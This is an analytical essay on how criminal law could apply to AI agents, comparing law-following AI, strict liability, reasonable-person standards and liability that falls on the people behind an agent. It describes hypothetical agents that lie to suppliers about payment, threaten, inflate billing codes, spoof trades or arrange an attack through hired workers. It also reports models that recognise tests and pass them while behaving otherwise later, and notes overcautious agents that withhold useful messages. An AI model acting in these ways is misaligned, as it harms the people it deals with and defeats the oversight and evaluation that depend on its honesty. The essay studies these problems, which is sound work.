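Companies are a more comfortable precedent. They too are artificial, and the law does more than fine them for breaking it. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors violate their duty to a company if they deliberately make it break the law.

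An obvious objection is that an agent has no mental states, so it cannot violate a law that requires one. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that many of the mental states in criminal law are plausibly functional. An intention, for instance, is largely a plan or disposition to bring something about. They also argue that lawmakers can choose whichever way of attributing mental states best protects people, without settling what an agent's mind is really like. In some cases, they think, it will be obvious that the agent had the required mental state. If an agent keeps urging a vulnerable person to send money to its principal, it is hard to describe this without saying that the agent meant to get the money.

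For harder cases, they suggest that a court could weigh everything that shaped the agent's behavior, including its instructions, its training and its recorded reasoning. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a similar method for deciding what a company intended. As a fallback, they would consider rewriting offenses to remove the mental elements. They leave the choice among these methods to future research. That is a large gap for anyone who wants to use their proposal as a specification today, because two of the five elements of theft by false pretense are mental.

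### Why the law and not morality

A developer who wants an agent to do more than obey its principal could give it moral principles instead of laws. O'Keefe and colleagues object that the developer would then be choosing the agent's morality. They cite the dispute in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which had produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Critics accused AI companies of building their employees' politics into their models.

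In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues list four advantages of the law over moral principles. First, the law is more legitimate, because elected representatives enact statutes and nobody elects the staff of an AI company. Second, the law has authoritative sources, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, whereas no list of moral principles is as widely accepted. Third, legal prohibitions tend to be more precise than moral ones. Fourth, courts can settle disputes about what a law means, whereas moral disputes may never be resolved.

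These advantages apply to the purchasing agent. Evaluators who disagree about whether its email was a false pretense can consult a jury instruction and more than a century of cases, neither of which comes with a rule that only requires honesty.

The advantages are weakest where an agent differs from a person. No court has decided whether an agent "knows" what is on page 300 of a document it has processed, so the law on that question is neither precise nor settled. The law's legitimacy also depends on the country, and an agent that rigorously followed a dictatorship's laws would serve the dictator very well.

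O'Keefe and colleagues argue that when developers need something beyond obedience to the principal, they should look to the law first. They accept that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect and that agents may need other constraints and some moral reasoning of their own.

### How far the proposal goes

The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the basic law of civil wrongs, and much less about rules such as the ban on jaywalking. They do not want agents to obey every law perfectly, and would sometimes let an agent do something it thinks may be illegal, because the law is often uncertain and nobody expects people to comply perfectly either. Perfectly enforcing every rule also has drawbacks.

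They are most confident about government work, where they would forbid deploying an agent in some high-stakes roles until it had passed a test of whether it follows the law. They are unsure what to require of private companies, and mention milder options such as making developers disclose which laws their agents are supposed to follow and how reliably the agents follow them. The purchasing agent is one of the cases they are unsure about.

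They also suggest that the law could let people cancel bad contracts that a henchman tricked them into. The supplier could then get out of the sale without proving that anyone at the buyer's company intended fraud.

O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but an agent that acted on eccentric conclusions could do a lot of damage. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would have to disregard ways of winning such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence, which change the verdict without making the conduct legal. A single judge whose ruling changed the behavior of millions of agents at once would also have enormous power. They suggest giving cases with such wide effects to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

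### Obeying laws that do not apply

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to avoid some of these difficulties. Developers could design agents to follow legal rules "as if" the agents were human, whether or not those rules bind them. An agent that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims about it, even if no fraud statute covers agents. This removes a step from the argument, because developers could do it now, without waiting for a legislature to make agents legal actors and without giving them personhood or rights. The survey is not an independent endorsement, since O'Keefe is one of its main contributors.

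This is the crime-if-human test turned into an instruction. Kolt and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as partial support for it. They call legal compliance a "lower bound", meaning that an agent should at least comply with the law and that developers may ask for more.

Someone still has to decide which laws the agent follows. Suppose the buyer is in California, the supplier is in Illinois and the agent runs on a server in Virginia. The agent's developer has to choose among three criminal codes, or have the agent work out which one governs each email. Kolt and colleagues list further choices, including how to interpret the rules and how much certainty of compliance to demand.

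They also think the law is useful for more than its prohibitions. Judges have developed methods for applying vague rules to new situations, and an agent could use the same methods to interpret a developer's specification. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires an agent to ask the principal for clarification. Under that rule, a purchasing agent with a failed payment and an impossible deadline could ask the manager what to do.

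Kolt and colleagues warn that intent and other concepts made for humans may not suit AI systems. Like the statutes, the words "as if" don't specify what state of mind to give the imagined human. Kolt and colleagues also point out that most existing tests measure how well a model performs legal tasks, not whether it obeys the law. An agent could explain theft by false pretense correctly and still commit it.

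### Blame, fairness and feasibility

Participants at the Cambridge workshop repeatedly worried that giving agents duties would distract attention from the companies that make them. A developer might try to avoid liability by blaming the agent in court. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and principals would also have a duty to make sure the agent follows the law. They also note that an employer is automatically liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee did something wrong. An agent with no legal duties can't do wrong in this sense, so its principal couldn't be liable in this way.

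This is a good answer as long as legislators impose both duties, but if they impose only the agent's duty, the critics are right. Kolt and colleagues say that designing agents to obey the law is no substitute for holding liable the people who are responsible for them.

Other participants thought it would be unfair, or at least unworkable, to give agents duties without any procedural rights. A court deciding whether an agent broke the law may need to give it a lawyer, an appeal and the chance to raise a defense. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this "seems correct", though they believe agents could have far fewer rights than most legal persons. A developer scoring an agent in a test still needs to consider its defenses, but doesn't need to appoint a lawyer for it.

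Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law is the easier part of making the legal actor exist in practice. Spain already has "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and associations of apartment owners in a building. They have their own tax numbers and assets, and people can sue them. Authorised unit trusts, a type of British investment fund, are similar. A regulator must approve them before they can operate, and can later suspend or close them. Hernandez Delgado suggests that an agent could have the same status, with money set aside to pay its fines and a license that a regulator could revoke.

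These examples show that something that is not a person can be sued, fined and licensed. They are less helpful for the mental element of a crime, because an investment fund acts through its managers and a court can infer the fund's intent from theirs. If an agent lies on its own initiative, there may be no manager whose intentions explain the lie.

Hernandez Delgado has more serious doubts about the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that current training methods cannot guarantee that an agent will follow the law. Hernandez Delgado sees no technical reason why making an agent obey laws should be easier than making it obey moral principles. In both cases, the hard part is getting the agent to follow any rule.

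A related difficulty is that an agent can follow the letter of a law while violating its spirit. An agent trained never to make a false statement about payment might write that it "submitted the payment on Monday", which is true, and leave out that the payment failed. To see what is wrong with this, the agent has to understand why the law forbids deception. Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes moral and social reasoning, which brings back the disagreements about values that the law was supposed to settle. The argument seems too strong, because judges regularly work out the purpose of statutes they dislike, and an agent could identify a law's purpose without its developer having to choose a morality for it. But it does show that a list of forbidden statements would not be enough.

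Hernandez Delgado's main concern is "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law while it is under evaluation and breaks it later. In experiments, some models have already recognized a test and adjusted their behavior to pass. This threatens the plan to test government agents before deployment, because a henchman that recognized the test would pass it too. Hernandez Delgado recommends a benchmark to detect agents whose respect for the law depends on the situation, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's self-concept, and continued monitoring after deployment, with limits on what the agent can do.

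## The view that the mental element should be dropped or replaced

Testing whether an agent follows the criminal law requires deciding what the agent knew and intended, and there is no agreed way to do this. Some scholars would avoid the question. Unlike a criminal trial, which has to establish whether a person deserves punishment, a behavioral specification exists to prevent harm, and the supplier loses $40,000 of goods whether the email was a lie or a mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues make this argument about false statements in commerce. They think that, as a matter of public policy, whether agents make harmful false statements matters more than whether they are morally culpable.

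The simplest way to apply this idea is an act-only test, which scores the act element and ignores the mental element, as the outward-conduct reading of the statutes does. One example is EU-Agent-Bench, which tests whether agents' actions comply with European Union law. Other proposals replace the mental element with a comparison of the agent to a reasonable person.

### Crimes that need no guilty mind

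Criminal law already has strict liability offenses, and Abbott and Sarch count them among the ways to make an AI system eligible for punishment. The U.S. Supreme Court traced the history of these offenses in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). In 1846 an English court held a man liable for possessing tobacco that he had no reason to suspect was adulterated. One judge said that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge. Three years later a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard without knowing that the customer was one. Massachusetts courts soon applied the same rule to sellers of adulterated milk.

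Lawyers call these public welfare offenses. Factories, fast traffic, crowded cities and the mass distribution of food and drugs had let one careless person injure many strangers. The injury was the same whatever the offender intended, and the offender could usually have prevented it with the care society could reasonably expect. Penalties were light, and a conviction did not gravely damage the offender's reputation.

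Much of this applies to agents. Thousands of companies may use the same purchasing agent, so a single fault can affect many suppliers, and the developer is usually in a better position than the suppliers to prevent it. A commenter on the online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* adds that a negligence rule could discourage companies from investigating their own models, because evidence of a risk might later be used to show carelessness, whereas under strict liability they gain nothing by staying ignorant. Another commenter objects to extending strict liability to criminal law, arguing that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills if the dog bites someone, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as if he had bitten the victim himself.

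American courts have kept strict liability within limits. Morissette, a scrap collector, took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings from an Air Force bombing range in Michigan and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge would not let the jury consider this, and he was convicted of stealing government property. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Theft is one of the oldest crimes, it carries heavy penalties and disgrace, and state courts had consistently required intent for it. The Court would not drop that requirement merely because Congress had left it out of the statute.

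The U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a man whose rifle had been altered so that it could fire automatically. Owning such a weapon without registering it carried up to ten years in prison. Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it, and the justices held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could. They cited the severe penalty and the long tradition of lawful gun ownership in the United States. Quoting an earlier case about food stamps, they declined to read the statute in a way that would "criminalize a broad range of apparently innocent conduct". Even public welfare offenses usually require some knowledge. A person who ships acid without the right papers may be guilty without knowing the regulations, but probably not if he thinks he is shipping distilled water.

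The Model Penal Code also limits the consequences of strict liability, which it calls absolute liability, by reducing an offense that rests on it to a "violation", the lowest grade. Hawaii has a similar rule in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Effect of absolute liability in reducing grade of offense to violation*. Its official commentary explains that a violation can lead to a fine or forfeiture but not to prison.

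Most of these limits protect defendants from prison and disgrace, which are not a concern when a developer scores an agent in a test. The worry about innocent conduct still applies, because an agent that avoids everything resembling a crime would be of little use to its principal.

### Negligence and ascribed intent

An offense that requires even negligence is by definition not a strict liability offense. Someone who took every reasonable precaution can be guilty under strict liability but not under a negligence rule. People sometimes use "strict liability" for any rule that does not require proof of what the defendant was thinking, a usage that Open Casebook's *Strict Liability* warns law students against.

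Under a third rule, an objective standard of intent, the law treats people as having intended something because of how they behaved, whatever was actually in their minds. In contract law, for example, a party's intention is what a reasonable person would take it to be. The table applies the three rules to a false message about payment.

| Rule | What the evaluator decides | A screen wrongly confirmed the payment | The agent never checked |
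|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whether the statement was false | Violation | Violation |
| Negligence | Whether the agent fell far short of reasonable care | No violation | Violation, if checking was easy |
| Ascribed intent | Whether the agent could have foreseen that it would mislead the supplier | No violation | Probably a violation, and it counts as deliberate |

Negligence and ascribed intent give similar answers here, but the agent that never checked was careless under a negligence rule, whereas under ascribed intent it committed fraud.

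### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), make the most general argument for objective standards in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Their premise is that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving an employee's work to a program. They think nobody should get a lighter duty of care by making this substitution.

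They propose a legal presumption that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably. Where the law is already stricter with humans, as it is with professionals who manage other people's money, they would make it just as strict when a program does the work.

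Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the best reason for the law to consider people's mental states is to protect human liberty. A public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats online understood that he was frightening people. Without such rules, people might keep quiet for fear of ending up in court. Ayres and Balkin point out that an AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear prosecution.

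Training can make an agent overcautious even though it does not fear prosecution. If a developer penalizes every message that turns out to be false or alarming, the agent may stop sending useful messages that carry a small risk of being either, and the principal loses the benefit of them. Ayres and Balkin consider a related objection, that people have a right to receive what AI programs write. They answer that the law does not protect someone who maliciously defames a public figure just because listeners want to hear it. Their answer covers harmful messages but not the harmless ones that an overcautious agent withholds.

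Ayres and Balkin's presumption of intent is also close to the trial judge's ruling that Morissette's criminal intent was "presumed by his own act". The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell a jury to presume intent from a single act. Ayres and Balkin could reply that this rule protects people, and that agents do not need the protection.

It is harder to decide who must be able to foresee a consequence. Suppose one payment in 200 fails after the screen has confirmed it. An agent that has just seen the confirmation has no particular reason to expect a failure. Its developer, who knows the failure rate, can be almost certain that some suppliers will ship goods without being paid. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers should not escape responsibility because the exact way a harm came about was novel or obscure. That seems right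 for developers, but it would be odd to conclude that the agent meant to deceive each supplier whose payment failed.

Ayres and Balkin focus mostly on the people behind the agent. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of crimes, they would compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care. They cite a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that would have removed the mental element from violations of securities law, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Standards like these are useful for judging a developer's precautions, but an evaluator cannot use them to score a particular email.

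In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) disagree with the premise. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Under their proposal, the answer could vary between areas of law, and agents would not become legal persons.

### Offenses with an asterisk

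O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a fallback that applies to the agent's own conduct, in case courts find no workable way to attribute mental states to agents. Their example is a misdemeanor called deceptive business practice, which covers making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A human is guilty only if they knew the statement was false or were reckless about it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent can make the false statement even if it is incapable of knowledge or recklessness. An agent that never made false or misleading statements to obtain someone else's property would comply with this law, whatever was going on inside it.

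They then suggest a less demanding version, in which an agent would commit the offense if it carried out the act element in a situation where a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harmful consequence. They call this "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the offense for humans. Legislators could go further and write a separate criminal code for agents that removes some mental elements or replaces them with objective equivalents.

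In the supplier case, an agent that opened the failure notice and then wrote that it had paid would commit the offense, because any reasonable person would have expected the supplier to ship without being paid. An agent that relied on a confirmation screen would not commit the offense. An obscure error code would not excuse an agent that could read it, because the standard assumes a reasonable person with the agent's capabilities.

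The agent that never checked is a harder case. If one payment in 200 fails, a reasonable person would not *expect* this one to fail, so the agent is innocent even if checking would have taken a second. Under a negligence rule, it could be at fault for ignoring a substantial risk that it had no good reason to take. The word "expected" therefore makes the offense closer to knowledge than to negligence, and a legislator who wanted to cover careless agents would need a different word.

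The offense also keeps part of the mental element. It applies to statements made in order to obtain property, so an evaluator still has to decide what the agent was trying to do. This is easy to decide when a purchasing agent has been told to get parts by Friday, but may be harder when an agent has several tasks.

### Whose idea of reasonable?

Participants at the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI debated what standard of care agents should meet. Reasonableness is attractive because many areas of law use it. If AI models' judgments of reasonableness match those of jurors, an agent could apply the standard to its own conduct, and evaluators could use a model to score thousands of messages.

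The most encouraging evidence is in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel 2025), which repeats three published experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments with language models as participants. Because a model has no memory of earlier sessions, Arbel could treat each session as a separate participant and randomly assign different versions of a scenario across sessions. This prevented a model from adjusting its answers for consistency. The scenarios were also unlikely to appear in the training data.

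Across about 10,000 simulated decisions, the models reproduced several patterns that differ from what law textbooks teach. When judging negligence, they gave more weight to whether other people take a precaution than to whether it is worth its cost. Like ordinary consumers, they also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

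The finding about negligence is only partly helpful to anyone who wants to use the standard on agents, because if most purchasing agents announce payments without checking them, jurors and models may both come to classify the practice as reasonable.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 numerical questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how far a used car's odometer may differ from its true mileage. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal one. Each model estimated the reasonable amount twenty times per question.

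The models' answers differed measurably from people's but mostly stayed within the human range. They varied less than people's did, and on some questions a model treated a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. The answers also tended to favor governments and corporations, and were closest to those of participants who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues regard these results as preliminary, and their short questions gave the models little context and no room to reason. Still, a bias toward corporations would be a serious flaw in a model that has to decide whether a large company's agent treated a small supplier reasonably.

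Even a model that matched jurors perfectly might apply too low a standard. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues quotes the argument that AI "can and should outperform humans on many tasks". An agent can read two hundred emails in seconds, so it may have less excuse than a tired clerk for missing a failure notice among them.

The report describes two alternatives. Under the first, an AI system behaves unreasonably if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems that do the same thing. This standard would become stricter as AI systems improved. Under the second, the conduct of both the AI system and its developer matters, and the developer is held to a lower standard of care the more reasonably the system behaved.

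### Counting lies and mistakes

An evaluator who ignores intent can't separate lies from honest errors. Suppose a purchasing agent sends 100,000 messages to suppliers, making an honest error about a payment in 500 of them and knowingly lying in 20. An act-only test flags all 520. It catches every lie, but lies make up less than 4% of the flagged messages, so an evaluator looking for them would have to read 26 messages on average to find each one.

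The total can also be misleading when comparing agents. An agent with 100 honest errors and 200 lies would have 300 flagged messages and look safer than the first agent, despite lying ten times as often. If repairing a faulty payment screen reduced the first agent's honest errors to 50, its total would fall from 520 to 70 without the agent lying any less.

The standard based on injury rates has the same weakness. If humans and AI systems together send false messages 1% of the time, an agent with a rate of 0.52% passes, even though it lied 20 times.

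A defender of the act-only test can reply that the 500 errors also cost suppliers money. If every false message causes the same loss, honest errors cause 96% of it, so a developer who worked only on the lies would leave most of the harm in place. Penalizing errors could also teach the agent to write "our system shows the payment as sent" instead of "we have paid". The first statement is true even if the bank later rejects the payment.

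This is a good reason to count the errors, but not to count them together with the lies. The losses probably differ, because a company that made an honest mistake will usually pay when the supplier complains, whereas an agent that lied may keep lying to avoid discovery. The remedies differ too. Engineers can repair a payment screen, but an agent that lies to meet a deadline may need retraining, and might also lie about a safety inspection.

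Replacing the mental element works better than dropping it. Suppose the agent relied on a confirmation screen in 400 of the honest errors and carelessly failed to check in the other 100.

| Rule | Messages flagged | Share that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 520 | 4% |
| Negligence | 120 | 17% |
| Deceptive business practice* | 20 | 100% |

The last row looks perfect only because it assumes that evaluators never misjudge what a reasonable person would have expected. If they were wrong about one false message in twenty, they would flag 25 honest errors and miss one lie. Fewer than half of the 44 flagged messages would then be lies.

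### When lawful and unlawful conduct look alike

An act-only rule against false statements is usable because an agent can do its job without making them. But other crimes closely resemble ordinary business, and intent distinguishes them from it. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in Morissette v. United States that a guilty state of mind can "make criminal an otherwise indifferent act".

Some threats are easy to condemn without asking about intent because no legitimate message looks like them. For example, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that fabricates humiliating images of a teenager and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over most of his cryptocurrency.

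Suppose two purchasing agents each write to a late supplier, "If the parts are not here by Friday, we will tell our customers why their orders are delayed." Each knows its supplier is trying to win a large new customer and fears bad publicity. One agent's principal has promised its customers an explanation of any delay, and the agent would have sent the same notice to any late supplier. The other agent has no such reason and chose the words to frighten the supplier into shipping. Both suppliers ship out of fear.

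An act-only test cannot distinguish the warning from the threat, because the words and the results are the same. The reasonable-person test cannot distinguish them either, because a reasonable person in either position would have expected the supplier to be afraid. If a developer forbade every message that combines a request with an unwelcome consequence, the agent could never mention a late fee, cancel an order over a missed deadline or warn that its principal might sue.

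Promises are even harder. Suppose an agent orders parts and promises to pay in thirty days, but its principal runs out of money and never pays the supplier. This is a breach of contract, but not fraud if the promise was sincere. An act-only rule against broken promises would blame the agent for something that happened weeks later, and the agent could be sure of obeying it only by never buying on credit.

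A reasonable-person test would catch an agent that promised payment from an account it could see was empty. It would miss an agent that planned to invent a complaint about the parts and refuse to pay, if its principal had plenty of money, because anyone looking at the account would expect the supplier to be paid. The evaluator can discover this fraud only by examining the agent's plan, which is evidence of what the agent intended.

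## The view that only the people behind an agent can commit a crime

Telling a threat from a warning requires evidence of intent, but the intent doesn't have to be the agent's. Many lawyers regard an agent as an instrument, like a forged check, and ask what the people who built, sold or used it intended. On this view, the purchasing agent never steals, but its manager, its developer or the company that runs it might.

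### Why treat an agent as an instrument

This is roughly the law today. U.S. federal criminal law applies to persons, and AI systems count as property, as Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026). Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that deny AI systems personhood. Legislators could change the law, so a defender of the view has to explain why they shouldn't.

One reason for this view is that nobody knows how to punish an agent. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if a court banned the copy that committed the crime, the user could open a new chat window and continue with another copy. If the court banned the whole model, it would also punish all the copies that had done nothing wrong. People are easier to deter. A manager who fears prosecution can take away the agent's access to email, and a developer can retrain it.

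The view also keeps the mental element in its traditional role. A jury still asks what a human being knew and wanted, so nobody has to decide whether software can know or intend anything. An honest manager whose agent goes wrong has the same protection as anyone else who causes harm by accident.

### Finding the guilty person

Courts have long dealt with people who get someone else to carry out a crime. In an old English case, *Saunders and Archer*, a man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who ate part of it and gave the rest to their child. The child died. Because the wife didn't know about the poison, she was what lawyers call an innocent agent, and the court convicted her husband of murder although he had never handed the child anything. A manager who orders an agent to lie about a payment is in the husband's position.

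People who help with a crime without directing it are accomplices only if they want it to succeed, and merely knowing about it is not enough, according to a Just Security guide. The guide compares two prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Prosecutors won convictions against Backpage's officers under a statute with a similar intent requirement. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials warned it that the sales were illegal, but it gave those pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped that case four days into the trial without saying why.

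A developer whose purchasing agent came with a feature for stalling unpaid suppliers would resemble Backpage, while the developer of a general-purpose agent would resemble FedEx, even if it knew that a few customers used the agent to cheat.

Some crimes require only recklessness, so a developer can be guilty of them without wanting any harm. Such prosecutions are rare and hard to win. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a show, and found no basis for charging the company testing the car.

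Prosecutors had more success against Marjorie Knoller, a Californian whose two large dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had been involved in about thirty earlier incidents, and people had repeatedly told her to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's supreme court held that the charge required awareness that she was endangering someone's life, "no more, and no less". According to Just Security, an AI developer would have to ignore warnings about as specific as those Knoller received for a similar conviction.

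A company can also be guilty of a crime under a 1909 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But an employee must have the guilty mind. Mihailis Diamantis explains in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019) that when software makes the decision, no employee has a mental state that a court can attribute to the company, so the inquiry ends. He worries that companies will automate too early because misconduct by an algorithm is legally safer for them than misconduct by staff.

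According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Columbia Law School Associate Mihailis Diamantis on Corporate Criminal Minds*, he proposes that jurors consider the company as a whole and infer its state of mind as they would an individual defendant's, instead of searching the staff for a guilty mind. Bradley (2016), in *Corporate Intent and Corporate Crime*, likewise writes that "We should infer intent from action" and adds that people already blame companies in much the way they blame individuals. Suppose a company's purchasing department sent twenty false payment notices to small suppliers, all just before a deadline. Jurors could conclude that the company meant to deceive without knowing which person or software agent wrote the notices.

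Diamantis, in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, borrows the philosophical theory that a person's mind includes aids such as calculators and Rolodexes. A company's mind would then include its algorithms. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis argues that companies control their algorithms and benefit from them, as they do with employees, which is the usual reason for holding companies responsible. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal measures of what a company knows when it relies on AI, and auditors and courts could check these measures.

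Under Diamantis's rule, a company that uses algorithms in place of employees has whatever mental state it would have had if employees had behaved in the same way. This is very close to the crime-if-human test, with the company as the defendant. Diamantis wants to avoid "science fictions like robot minds", and formally his rule does. But jurors who infer a company's intent from emails that only an agent wrote reason about the agent's conduct just as they would if the agent were on trial. They could also convict the company when no person in it had committed a crime.

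### Two trading programs

Courts have already looked for the mental element in the people behind simpler software. In 2011 Michael Coscia traded commodity futures with two programs he had commissioned. To sell copper contracts at slightly more than the market price, the programs placed a small sell order at that price and then much larger buy orders, which gave other traders the impression of a surge in demand. Once the small order had sold, the programs cancelled the large ones. They then did the same in reverse to buy contracts back cheaply. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second, and Coscia made $1.4 million in ten weeks.

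Spoofing, which Congress made a crime in 2010, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Cancelling an order is normal in itself. Coscia argued that because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs.

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple distinguished Coscia from legitimate traders by the design of his programs. They cancelled the large orders after a short time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as a large order began to be filled, or once the small orders had been filled. Together these rules "clearly indicate an intent to cancel". A legitimate trader may also set an order to cancel automatically, but only if something happens later, whereas Coscia never meant to trade on his large orders. Consistent with this design, other traders on the Chicago exchange filled 36% of his small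 orders and 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The appeals court upheld the conviction and the three-year prison sentence.

The judges had cancellation rules that a person had written and a witness who remembered being asked for them, so they did not need to ask what the programs intended. A developer who trains an agent may never write such a rule or tell anyone else to write one.

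The other case was a civil contract dispute in Singapore. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. The programmer, Mr. Boonen, had set the program to offer ether at a "deep price" of ten bitcoins each if the exchange's list of orders ran empty. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange thinned out the orders and caused its system to buy ether automatically for some customers at B2C2's price, far above the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades. It argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers were mistaken.

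No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer has set it to do, so the programmer's knowledge is what counts. The judges asked whether Boonen had set the deep price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not, so B2C2 won on this point. He had set the price mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" of failures to predict the trades.

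Quoine wanted the judges to imagine what the traders would have agreed to if they had met on a trading floor just before the deal. The court called this "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to let algorithms trade for them. A critic of the crime-if-human test could say the same about imagining a human buyer in the agent's place. The comparison is imperfect because Quoine's customers had agreed to automated trading, and a deceived supplier has not.

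The court also held that if the person running a program learns of a mistake and lets the program continue in order to exploit it, it does not matter that they did not foresee the mistake when they wrote the program. This reasoning applies well to a modern agent, but the court's reasoning about programmers does not, because a language model can write different emails in response to the same instruction, and nobody programmed it to write the false one.

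### When every human is innocent

These doctrines cover a good deal of the supplier case. The table assumes that the agent's false email got the supplier to ship.

| What the people did | Who could be guilty of theft |
|---|---|
| The manager tells the agent to write that it has paid | The manager, acting through an innocent agent |
| The developer designs and sells the agent to help buyers get goods without paying | The developer, as an accomplice of the buyers who use it for this |
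| The manager discovers that the agent invents payments when a deadline is near, and leaves it running | Possibly the manager, who is practically certain that it will deceive more suppliers |
| The manager asks for parts by Friday, the developer has trained the agent to be honest, and it lies anyway | No person |

The last row is the problem for this view. The supplier has lost its goods through conduct that would be theft if a human buyer had done it, but under this view nobody has committed theft.

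*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) gives two more examples. In the first, a struggling hospital tells an agent to prepare its bills to the government, maximize receipts and obey the law. The agent works out that the hospital is failing and starts using billing codes that inflate the payments. In the second, a trading firm tells its agent to obey securities law, but the agent has learned from a copy of the federal code that predates the ban on spoofing. It concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale.

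The trades in the second example could be identical to Coscia's. But no one could testify about a decoy, as Park did, and the firm's instructions are evidence that it wanted to stay within the law. A prosecutor could show at most that someone was negligent in training or supervising the agent, but the statutes require that a person acted knowingly or willfully. Courts are also reluctant to imprison people for what others did without their knowledge. The company's guilt depends on that of its employees.

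Opaque software makes all of this harder to prove. Peterson and Nolette quote the lawyer Yavar Bathaee, who wrote in 2020 that an AI system is unlikely to have "an ascertainable intent that can be examined or queried". In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Bathaee argued that opacity also makes foreseeability and causation difficult to establish. If engineers cannot reconstruct why an agent lied, a prosecutor will struggle to show that they should have foreseen the lie. Opacity therefore remains a problem when the question moves from the agent to its developer, because what the developer could foresee depends on how the agent works.

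The gap widens when an agent hires people. Krook imagines an agent that plans a terrorist attack and divides the preparation among strangers from an online labor platform. One buys fertilizer, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space and a fourth finds out where a big sporting event will be held. Each errand is legal, and none of the workers can guess what theirs is for. At least one website already lets agents hire people, so far for errands such as handing a man a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

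All four strangers are innocent agents, like the wife who passed on the apple. Under the doctrine, a court looks to whoever arranged the crime, which is the user if a user asked for the attack. But if the agent came up with the attack while pursuing a harmless goal, the crime was arranged by software, which cannot be guilty of anything on the instrument view.

Krook works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired people would be liable. Of the twenty outcomes, one is clear liability, for a user who sets out to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended or how careless they were, and in nine there is none. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine outcomes are for the agent itself, which is never liable under the law. Among the human parties, only four of fifteen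 outcomes are no liability. However, two of those four are for the user and the developer in the scenario where an agent turns a lawful request into a crime, so the only people who could be liable there are the hired people, who may have known nothing.

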